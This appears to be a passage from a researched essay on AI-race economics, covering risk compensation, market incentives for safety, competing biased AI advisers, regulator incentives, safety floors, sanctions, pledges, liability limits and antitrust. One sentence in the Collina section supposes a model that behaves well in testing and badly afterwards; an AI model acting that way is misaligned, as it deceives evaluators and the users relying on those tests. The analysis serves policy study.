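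Which developer it is best to subsidise also depends on θ. If either developer could cause the disaster and θ is low, helping the less productive one is safer, because a developer that falls far behind cuts corners. If θ is higher, helping the more productive one is better, because a larger lead relieves it of pressure. At the highest values of θ in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, it is better to subsidise neither developer than to subsidise either one.

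Helping the more cautious developer may lead its rival to cut corners to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, this policy reliably improves safety when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two differ only moderately, subsidising the less cautious one can be safer. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many values but did not prove them. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, concludes that changing prices isn't especially promising and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

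### How much of the gain survives

Developers keep the full safety gain if they neither raise performance nor cut safety work in response. This can happen if they are already at the performance boundary, or if a rule fixes both choices. A limit on performance alone isn't enough. When A doubles from 10 to 20, holding performance at its old level brings the final risk down from 11.9 to 10.7 percent. This is still above the 8.9 percent for unchanged behaviour, because developers cut their safety compute by about a third.

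Part of the safety gain from easier alignment remains if developers want more performance but each increase costs more than the last, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. The gain can disappear, or safety can decline, if fear of disaster holds developers back and the improvement makes a much stronger system worth the risk. Small improvements are the most likely to have this effect, since they can end developers' caution while most of the danger remains.

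It isn't clear how much caution AI developers could give up if alignment got easier. One commenter on Trammell's essay sees little restraint at present, in which case safety work would reduce risk without much loss of caution to offset it. Trammell tends to agree, but he expects restraint to matter more once a system could bring enormous benefits or a catastrophe.

Some safety methods also improve the product, so developers adopt them without being pushed, but this doesn't guarantee a safer industry. Trammell mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It makes AI more reliable, but it may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. In the two-developer example, a method that doubled the productivity of both safety and performance work would leave the risk at 16.7 percent, because the risk depends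 only on the ratio of A to B.

Other methods barely reduce a system's usefulness. These help most if they make modest systems safer without also making much stronger ones safer, because developers then have no new reason to push performance. Keeping the loss of usefulness small may not be enough to get a method adopted. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that lost usefulness may be less than half of what determines whether a safety measure is politically feasible.

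Even so, the partial gain is large. The chance of disaster falls from 16.7 to 11.9 percent, and users may benefit from the better performance. Developers also take time to respond, so the risk is lower in the meantime.

### What this means for funding

A funder who ignores developers' responses will overestimate how much research reduces risk. Suppose a $100 million programme doubles A from 10 to 20. It appears to cost about $13 million per percentage point of risk removed, but the true figure is $21 million. If A starts at 1, the apparent figure is $8 million and the true figure is about $49 million. The programme may still be worth funding, but policies that stop developers from offsetting the gain become more valuable alongside it.

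The kind of research also matters. Modeling Cooperation finds that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk, and so can helping the laggard when the leader is already at the performance boundary. Research that reveals how dangerous a system is differs from research that makes it safer, because it can make developers more cautious. Stafford and colleagues suggest that weapons researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings until they add up to a large improvement. Waiting is harmful if developers are about to deploy the dangerous version anyway, but the delay might matter less if AI systems doing alignment research produced large improvements quickly.

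Outside funding can also replace work that companies would have paid for themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than a dollar spent on capability. Extra money for commercially useful safety work then changes little, so the essay favours ambitious alignment research, policy advocacy and ways to verify treaties. It also suggests that preventing small failures could be slightly harmful, because visible failures prompt governments to act. This argument depends on governments responding well and the failures staying small.

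*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* describes the opposite worry to risk compensation. Cautious laboratories may respond to safety research by spending more on precautions and refusing profitable contracts, while reckless ones ignore it and attract the investors. The industry could then become more dangerous even if no laboratory became less careful. A rule requiring every developer to adopt the new precautions would remove the cautious laboratories' disadvantage, so the argument is a better reason to fund work on such rules alongside the research than to abandon the research.

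## When competition rewards safety

A careful developer can gain customers if buyers prefer safer products. Parents often pay extra for safe baby products, and some carmakers advertise how well their cars protect passengers. But buyers don't always reward safety. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of its customers bought them.

Competition increases the safety work that attracts customers and reduces the safety work that takes money or time from work that would attract more of them. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files is both dangerous and a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Race models mainly concern the safety work that a developer wouldn't pay for just to improve its product.

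A race is much more dangerous when it can harm outsiders. But a developer may take risks even if it alone would suffer, because speed is more valuable in a closer contest. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment took this kind of risk.

### Firms that pay for their own accidents

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how rivalry can increase safety work. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

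The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, does further safety training for its own purposes, and decides how much to sell.

Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so a firm with a safer chatbot can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. That part of the gain is worth nothing to the firms as a group. Let m be the number of firms and γ the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Tsoy's formulas imply that the share of a firm's gain that comes from its rivals is

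γ × (m − 1) ÷ (2 + γ × (m − 2)).

With five firms and γ at 0.5, the share is 57 percent. Each firm counts this as a benefit of safety training, so it does more of that training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The table shows the safety work behind each firm's chatbot when γ is 0.5, the provider does little of that work itself, and doubling safety work halves the accident costs that training can prevent. Values are scaled so that the amount two competing firms choose is 100.

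| Firms | What each firm chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and consumers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| **5** | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| **10** | 67 | 33 | 65 |

The last column includes what consumers gain from buying the products, but not any direct harm they suffer from accidents. Counting that harm would usually raise the ideal amount of safety work if training can prevent most of the harm.

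As more firms compete here, each does less safety work on its chatbot, because it has fewer sales and so gains less from a safer product. The amount of safety work that would be ideal for the industry falls faster, so the firms exceed it by more.

The provider may do too little safety work. Its training benefits every firm, but it receives only part of the gain because it pays for the training before it negotiates each fee. Suppose it captures half of each firm's gain through a subscription fee, and quadrupling its training only doubles the value to each firm. Under the formulas, it then does a quarter of the training that would be best for the group. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more training, but they cannot do so because each negotiates separately.

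This shortfall wastes money but doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe. As long as the firms still do some training of their own, they make up the difference and reach the level of safety they want. With enough firms, the provider's training can become so valuable that the firms stop doing their own. After that, adding firms makes every chatbot safer.

Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. Safety depends on how much of the harm the companies in the supply chain bear in total. If the firms in the table bore only 1 percent of the harm instead of all of it, they would do a tenth of the safety work, and preventable accidents would be ten times as common.

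Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which become predictably less frequent as developers add training data. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes and assumes that no firm gains enough from AI to drive its rivals out of business.

The competition in this model is between the developer's customers, not between developers. In an extension with several providers, where customers find it costly to switch, providers charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. The model therefore provides little evidence about whether rivalry between leading AI companies makes them careful.

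### Biased advisers in competition

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study rivalry between AI providers. They ask whether several models can serve a user well when none of them shares her aims.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI models built or sponsored by drug companies. Some invented numbers show how competition could help her. Suppose drugs A and B each suit half of the patients. The right drug cures 80 percent of patients and the wrong one cures 60 percent. The AI models can identify which drug a patient needs, but the doctor can't. Each company values a cure at 1, adds 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug, and subtracts 0.3 if she prescribes its rival's.

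If only A's maker offered a model, that model could recommend drug A for everyone, and 70 percent of patients would recover. B's maker would value this outcome at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It could win the doctor over by offering an accurate model. Each drug would go to half of the patients, 80 percent would recover, and B's maker would value the outcome at 0.8. A's maker couldn't win her back with a biased model. The doctor ends up with accurate advice even though both companies would like to mislead her.

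This works because the two biases cancel. Collina and colleagues require that some weighted average of the providers' aims, with no negative weights, come within ε of the user's aims in every situation. Nobody needs to know the weights. If the user tests all the models and picks the best one, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. In the example, a simple average removes the bias, so ε is 0. But if both companies also wanted doctors to prescribe more drugs than patients need, no average would remove that preference and competition wouldn't correct it.

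Experiments suggest that the condition can hold. Collina and colleagues made 100 AI raters by rewording one prompt and had them score 1,000 moral scenarios, then did the same with another prompt for films. The best weighted mix of raters had 52 percent less error than the best single rater on the scenarios and 75 percent less on the films. Mixes of nine language models' answers to opinion polls also matched individual Americans' answers better than any single model's did. In small simulated markets, the user generally did better as providers joined, and adding a second provider often brought a large gain.

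However, the raters in the first experiments differed mainly in the wording of their prompts, and AI companies' commercial aims may not be spread as favorably around their users' aims.

The condition could also hold if every developer tried to match the user's aims and missed in a random direction, because the average of many such attempts would be close to those aims. With ten possible actions and ten situations, the formula requires 415 independent providers to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, on a scale where the user's payoff runs from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough in practice. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they train their models in similar ways, so their errors probably overlap.

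The user must also know how each model will behave before she chooses, and the provider must not change the model afterwards. A model that behaved well during testing and badly later would defeat the mechanism. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised and assumes people draw the right conclusions from the models' outputs.

The doctor's models only give advice, and the guarantee concerns how well they serve her own aims. It offers no protection if an AI system acts without her, or if the user wants to hurt someone else.

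### Users who watch the regulator

Users who can't judge an AI system may still be able to judge the organisation that checks it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups whose members copy whatever works best for others in their group. Users decide whether to adopt AI, and developers decide whether to make it safe. Regulators, who could be private auditors, decide whether to bear the cost of enforcing the rules.

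If users ignore a regulator's record, the regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, because it receives the same funding and saves the cost of enforcement. Developers then build unsafe AI. Users adopt it if it still does them more good than harm, and otherwise avoid AI altogether.

A government could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this can produce a cycle. Enforcement leads developers to comply, so regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody left to catch. Developers then go back to cutting corners until enforcement is worthwhile again.

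Users can break this cycle if they adopt AI only when its regulator has a good reputation, because a regulator that stops enforcing the rules then loses its funding. In one of Alalawi and colleagues' examples, the funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so regulators enforce. Developers comply because building safely costs 0.5, less than the 1.5 penalty for building unsafely.

If enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding, regulators have no reason to enforce. Discerning users may then reject AI that would have benefited them despite its faults. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for the most advanced systems, because evaluators need the same scarce experts and computing hardware as developers.

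They also concede that the model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies. Refusing to adopt AI is effective in the model because it lets users escape harm, but a bystander harmed by somebody else's AI can't escape that way.

### Hospitals with and without fixed prices

Experience in other industries shows that the effect of competition depends on what rivals compete over. In 2006, England's National Health Service (NHS) changed how its hospitals competed. Patients could now choose a hospital and see information about its quality and timeliness. The government also began to set prices, which buyers and hospitals had previously negotiated.

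In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied a reform that made hospitals compete for patients. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains that hospitals were then paid only if they attracted patients, and that patients' choices depended on quality because prices were fixed. The study compared changes in areas where hospitals could easily compete with changes in areas where they couldn't, using data from 162 hospitals with about 68,000 discharges a year each. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

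In the 1990s, by contrast, hospitals competed on price as well as quality, and Propper's earlier research with other colleagues found more deaths from heart attacks where competition was stronger.

Price competition can reverse the effect. Suppose a hospital charges £5,000 per patient, spends £4,000 treating each one, and treats 100 patients, for a profit of £100,000. The table shows its profit after three possible changes.

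| Change | Patients | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed price, few rivals: spend £200 more on each patient** | 110 | £88,000 |
| **Fixed price, many rivals: spend £200 more on each patient** | 130 | £104,000 |
| **Negotiated price, many rivals: spend £200 less and cut the price by £200** | 130 | £130,000 |

When prices are fixed, a hospital gains from paying for better care only if it can attract enough patients from its rivals. The same rivalry can reward worse care when prices are negotiated. The last row assumes that buyers notice the lower price but not the lower quality. If they noticed both, the hospital might gain no patients.

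The English comparison is valid only if trends in the two kinds of area would otherwise have been similar. Later studies of the fixed-price period reached different conclusions. Evidence from other countries is also mixed. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, also pays hospitals fixed prices. Competition had no clear effect on its patients' deaths from heart attacks in the 1980s but reduced them in the 1990s. A study in Italy found that competition had no effect on an index of deaths and readmissions.

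AI companies set their own prices. Their customers can easily compare prices, speed and capability test scores, but usually find it harder to compare safety. In this respect the market looks more like the English hospital market of the 1990s.

### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and compete to publish each one first. Spending more time on a structure usually improves it but increases the chance that another team will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this competition affects quality using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective criteria.

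They used what scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other researchers would cite each structure. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

The more important structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race than the less important ones, whose rate was about 6 percent. Scientists finished the more important structures two and a half months (11 percent) sooner, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

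Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why structures of important proteins are lower in quality. Adjusting for the proteins' size, a rough guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap only to about 0.6 standard deviations. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, a gap of about 0.5 remained. The link between importance and low quality was also weaker among federally funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and only about a fifth of their structures ever appeared in journals.

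These figures measure competition indirectly, through the importance of the project. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that varied how much competition scientists believed a project faced. Across several fields, scientists who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

The rewards for coming first are smaller than one might expect. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, although the winners received more attention. A race can evidently lower quality even when the winner doesn't take everything.

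Anyone could look up the quality of a structure, so hidden information can't explain the rushed work. The scientific community gave credit for being first, and much of the cost of poor work fell on the researchers who later had to improve it. They eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but this usually required a new experiment, which cost around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

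### Why customers won't pay to prevent a catastrophe

Customers notice many ordinary faults in AI because they run into them repeatedly. They can't learn about the risk of a catastrophe this way, since a system may work well for years before causing one. They would have to rely on tests and on the people who run them.

Better information may not be enough, because a customer who switches to a safer product gets almost none of the benefit. Suppose a million people use a risky AI model, and a safer one costs $100 more a year. If they all switched, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall by 1 percentage point, which would be worth $100,000 to each of them at $10 million a life. But if each person contributes equally to the risk, someone who switches alone lowers it by only a millionth as much, which is worth 10 cents to them. A well-informed customer who cared only about their own survival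 would keep the risky model.

Patients who choose a better hospital get better care. Airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft's maintenance, but they can avoid an airline with a bad record and so avoid its crashes. By contrast, nobody can avoid a global catastrophe by choosing a different AI company, so that risk gives customers little reason to look for a safer one. Bank customers with insured savings also have little reason to look for a safer bank, because the insurance covers their losses.

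The developer doesn't bear all of the harm either. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and if a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to sue it. Its managers and employees would die too, but developers in race models face the same danger and may still take too much risk.

What AI companies compete for may also change. While they compete for paying customers, reliability helps them win. If they come to believe that the first company to build a much more powerful system will gain a lasting advantage, their position will be closer to that of the structural biologists. Later teams repaired most of the biologists' mistakes, but an irreversible catastrophe would leave no later team to do so.

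Competition could reduce catastrophic risk as a side effect. Businesses want AI agents that follow instructions, stay within their permissions and report their mistakes, and these qualities would probably make a dangerous system easier to control. Developers can recover the cost of these improvements from customers. But they have much less commercial reason to study a failure that no customer has seen, or to delay a popular product because of one.

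Large buyers may have a stronger reason to pay for that work. A government that bought AI for all one million people in the example would count the $100,000 benefit to each of them, so the safer model would easily be worth an extra $100 per person. But the government would need to know which model was safer, and its spending would have less effect if people elsewhere kept using the risky one.

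## How regulation changes developers' choices

Besides buying safe AI, a government can set a minimum level of safety, punish developers that take risks, shrink the reward for winning, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. Each measure affects a different part of a developer's decision, and a badly designed rule can lower safety.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

For many AI products, one company builds a general-purpose model and a second, specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

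The regulator moves first and announces the floors. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the general-purpose developer brings the model to safety level x, and the specialist raises it to y or gives up, in which case neither earns anything. Revenue grows with final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the simplest version gives these payoffs:

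developer: y ÷ 2 − x²

specialist: y ÷ 2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to bring the product's safety to 0.4, and the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to supply all 0.4. The specialist then earns only 0.04, but that is better than giving up. The developer earns 0.2 for no effort, slightly more than before, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

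| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Payoffs (developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| **0.3, specialist only** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| **0.4, specialist only** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20, 0.04 |
| **0.6, specialist only** | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.30, 0 |
| **0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

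If the two companies split revenue equally, every specialist-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. The range narrows as the developer's share falls, and at 20 percent it runs only from 0.45 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some backfiring floor exists whenever both companies receive a share and costs have this form. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety.

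The last row of the table shows the best outcome for safety, and both companies also earn more than they would without regulation. They couldn't reach this outcome through voluntary promises, because once the developer had brought the model to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.31 instead of 0.25). The developer would then earn less than it does without any deal. Rules for both companies make the promises binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason companies ask for regulation.

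In Tsoy's supply-chain model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, no safety floor backfires. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Costs matter because, in Laufer and colleagues' formulas, the specialist adds the same 0.25 to safety no matter how safe the model it receives is, so a developer that invests less in safety ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor removes this penalty by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. Tsoy's firms already fill the gap, up to the level of safety they want. A floor below that level changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces anyone's effort, although a very strict floor may lead firms to stop using the AI or the provider to leave the market.

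The right form of regulation depends on whether a specialist can do the safety work a developer skips. A travel agency, for example, can train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it probably can't find a hidden fault in the underlying model, so a rule that covered only the agency would leave that work undone.

The EU's AI Act divides duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them and companies that deploy those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and that the original provider has to cooperate. Some cooperation is unavoidable because a model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises once another company connects the model to new tools.

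### Punishing developers that take risks

Floors work only if breaking them is costly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study when such punishment is useful. Two teams race for a prize. A team that ignores safety is s times as fast, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams copy whatever has worked best for others. If the prize is much larger than the revenue earned along the way, there are three zones:

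- If p is below 1 − 1/s, teams take risks and are better off on average for doing so.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), teams would be better off if all of them were careful, but risk-taking spreads anyway.
- If p is higher still, carefulness spreads without any help.

If risky teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the middle zone covers setback chances from 33 to 78 percent. The next table shows the teams' expected payoffs at one point in each zone, when the prize is worth 100 per unit of time to two careful teams.

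| | 20% setback risk | 50% setback risk | 90% setback risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| **Both risky** | 60 each | 37.5 each | 7.5 each |
| **One risky, one careful** | 120 and 0 | 75 and 0 | 15 and 0 |

A regulator that forces everyone to be careful raises the average payoff from 37.5 to 50 in the middle column but lowers it from 60 to 50 in the left column. Early in a technology's life, the regulator may not know which column applies, and by the time it does, the technology may be too entrenched to control.

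The figure of 60 includes only what the teams earn. If a setback also cost the public as much as the prize is worth, two risky teams with a 20 percent risk would create a combined value of 90 per unit of time, compared with 100 for two careful teams. If a technology could cause a catastrophe, there may be very little useful risk-taking for regulation to prevent.

Han and colleagues' results also change if the race is long and ordinary revenue matters more than the final prize. Careful teams can then prevail at a setback risk of 60 percent, and in some cases society would benefit if teams took more risks than they choose to.

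Competitors can do some of the punishing themselves, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a careful team that can slow a risky rival by giving up some of its own speed. This reduces risk-taking in the middle zone even if the punisher loses as much speed as its target. However, if punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Rewards that speed up careful teams don't have this side effect, but they usually reduce risk-taking less in the middle zone. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

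Another option is to punish only those who break a promise. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), teams may pledge to be careful, and a pledge takes effect only if both make it. A team that declines can take risks without penalty, but its rival then does the same. At a 50 percent setback risk, two teams that keep a pledge get 50 each, compared with 37.5 if both take risks, so pledging spreads. At a 20 percent risk, taking risks would get them 60 each, so they decline to pledge. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) shows that sanctions tied to pledges reduce risk-taking in the middle zone without the over-regulation that blanket sanctions cause.

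The scheme works even if the regulator doesn't know the risk, but the penalty is essential. Without it, a team that secretly broke its pledge at a 50 percent risk would get a payoff of 75. The White House Accord has pledges but no penalty. The scheme also depends on teams suffering from their own setbacks and learning from each other's. If most of the harm falls on the public, or if the first disaster is irreversible, developers may decline pledges that society needs.

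In an exploratory analysis of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who took a risk in the first round also tended to take more risks later. A penalty may therefore be less effective if it arrives after developers have settled into a fast pace than if they expect it from the start.

### Paying private regulators

Someone has to detect unsafe development before anyone can punish it. One proposal is for governments to license private regulators, set their targets and require every AI company to hire one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask how governments should pay these regulators.

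Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails, as it does in Alalawi and colleagues' model, because a good regulator ends up with no unsafe companies to catch. In one example, good tools cost a regulator 1 and the government pays up to 1.2 in bounties. If companies behave safely only when a good regulator is watching, a regulator with good tools earns no bounties and loses 1, while one without them breaks even. Regulators therefore don't invest in good tools, and companies stay unsafe.

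Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back if it misses an unsafe company. A regulator with good tools then keeps the 1.2 and makes 0.2, while one that detects nothing loses the payment and makes 0. In general, the payment must exceed

c ÷ (1 − q²),

where c is the extra cost of good tools and q is a poor regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. It is squared because two companies compete and the regulator has to catch both.

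Even this payment doesn't get every regulator to invest. If both companies are unsafe regardless, a good regulator with a 60 percent chance of catching each one catches both only 36 percent of the time. It therefore expects to keep 0.43 of the 1.2 payment, which doesn't cover its costs. A payment above 2.8 would cover them, but it would also attract strict regulators to low-risk technologies, where they would slow useful work.

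The government also needs its own way to find the companies that a regulator missed. It might learn about ordinary failures from complaints and accidents, but taking back a fee does little good if the first sign of a missed fault is a catastrophe.

### Giving away part of the prize

Under a *windfall clause*, each developer pledges to give a share of any enormous future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity.

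Let τ be the share pledged, and let w be how bad a developer considers the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × w).

Losing becomes less painful, because the winner's profits partly go to causes the loser also values, so the leader can afford to be safer.

In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The table shows what happens if w is 0.2.

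| Share pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **50%** | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| **65%** | 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Both developers gain from giving away most of the profits because they are much more likely to survive to earn them. The leader wouldn't pledge more than 65 percent because it is already completely safe at that level. It would refuse any pledge if w were above 0.71, or if its lead were large enough for full safety without one.

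Developers could also sign before they know who is ahead. To guarantee full safety in every case, they would have to pledge everything. In the paper's main example with two developers, this is worthwhile for both if w is below about 0.4. The limit is higher with more developers or more enmity between them, because a dangerous race leaves each with less to lose by signing.

A pledge to donate profits from AI can be written to take effect only once every developer has joined, so that none has a reason to wait for others to sign. Enforcing the pledge is harder, since a company with very large profits might be able to obstruct the courts. The pledge also works only if the winner can share the prize, so it does little to calm a race between developers who want to control the technology themselves.

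### When damages exceed what a company owns

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Shavell's analysis of accident law, liability should fall on those who can prevent harm most cheaply. If several companies can each reduce the harm, any company that faces no liability will probably do too little to reduce it.

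*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that under American product liability law, courts hold every company in the supply chain liable to the injured person and let the companies work out who ultimately pays. The EU has extended strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, to makers of defective software and components, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that these rules are hard to apply to the provider of a defective model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes California's case against the OpenAI Foundation as a test of whether laws written for people can deal with breaches by AI models and agents.

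Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its new system has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. Testing that costs $3 billion would halve this chance. It would reduce society's expected loss by $5 billion but the developer's by only $1 billion, because the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion. The developer therefore skips the tests, and would do so even if the harm were ten times greater.

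The tests would pay for themselves only if the developer stood to lose at least $300 billion. A start-up with $10 billion would save only $100 million by testing, and a large company might put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. Choi and colleagues' rule for a monopolist, which limits liability to the firm's share of the benefits, may not avoid the problem. If that share were a quarter, the firm would be liable for $125 billion of the harm here, which is less than the $300 billion needed.

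A government could make the developer insure the other $400 billion. If the insurer could verify the tests, running them would lower a fair premium by $4 billion, so the developer would do it. But insurers have limited assets too, and none could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurer as well.

Courts could instead award extra damages for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of larger ones. If the same tests cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 20 to 10 percent, damages of more than $20 billion for that accident would make testing worthwhile. This works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. A fine for skipping the tests is simpler. It would only need to exceed $2 billion, which the developer could afford. The largest harms therefore require rules that apply before an accident, rather than liability.

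### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a government, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the whole AI industry to cooperate on slowing development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers of all four in a federal court in California, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country.

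The plaintiffs argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are in themselves a danger to safety. The executives' public expressions of support may not amount to an agreement or commit their companies to anything.

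According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself or if companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. These alternatives don't reduce risk equally. In Gan's example, one laboratory's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as the same limit would if it applied to all three.

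Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver, and wrote that the government could mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them, as Huamani reports. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of these experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

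Antitrust guidance could help with the easier forms of cooperation. For example, regulators could say that companies may share testing methods but may not discuss prices. An agreement on release dates or the pace of research is harder to distinguish from ordinary collusion, because both make customers wait longer for better products. An exemption could also give large companies cover to agree on standards that smaller competitors can't afford.

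Even a full waiver would only make an agreement legal. As in Gan's example, the agreement wouldn't last unless somebody could penalise companies that broke it. A law that set the pace would solve both problems, since companies that obey a common rule don't need to agree with each other.

### Governments have incentives too

The models above assume an outside regulator who picks a rule and keeps to it, but real governments respond to companies, voters and other countries.

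Companies can gain from influencing where a rule applies. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a safety floor of 0.6 for the specialist alone raises the general-purpose developer's payoff from 0.19 to 0.30 and leaves the specialist with nothing. This gives the developer a reason to lobby for rules on uses of AI rather than on the models. If it also persuades the regulator to weaken the floor to 0.4, the product is less safe than without regulation. Large companies may also support strict rules for everyone because, as Han and colleagues note, heavy regulation is harder on small start-ups.

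Rivalry between states can recreate the race that regulation was meant to stop. Suppose two governments each decide whether to let their national developer take risks, using the payoffs for a 50 percent setback risk. Each government does better by allowing risks, whatever the other does, so both allow them and get a payoff of 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if both were strict. A government that counts the harm to its own public has more reason to be strict, but strict rules at home give little protection against a disaster that spreads from abroad.

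Governments can also postpone rules they have already passed. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, came into force in July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A delay gives companies more time to comply, but it penalises those that prepared early, because they paid for work that their competitors could put off. If companies expect further delays, they have less reason to prepare for the new dates.

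In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A developer that waits 30 days falls behind only if its rivals don't wait too. If it waits alone, it loses up to a month, which in Gan's calibrated example would raise a rival's odds against it by about 8 percent.

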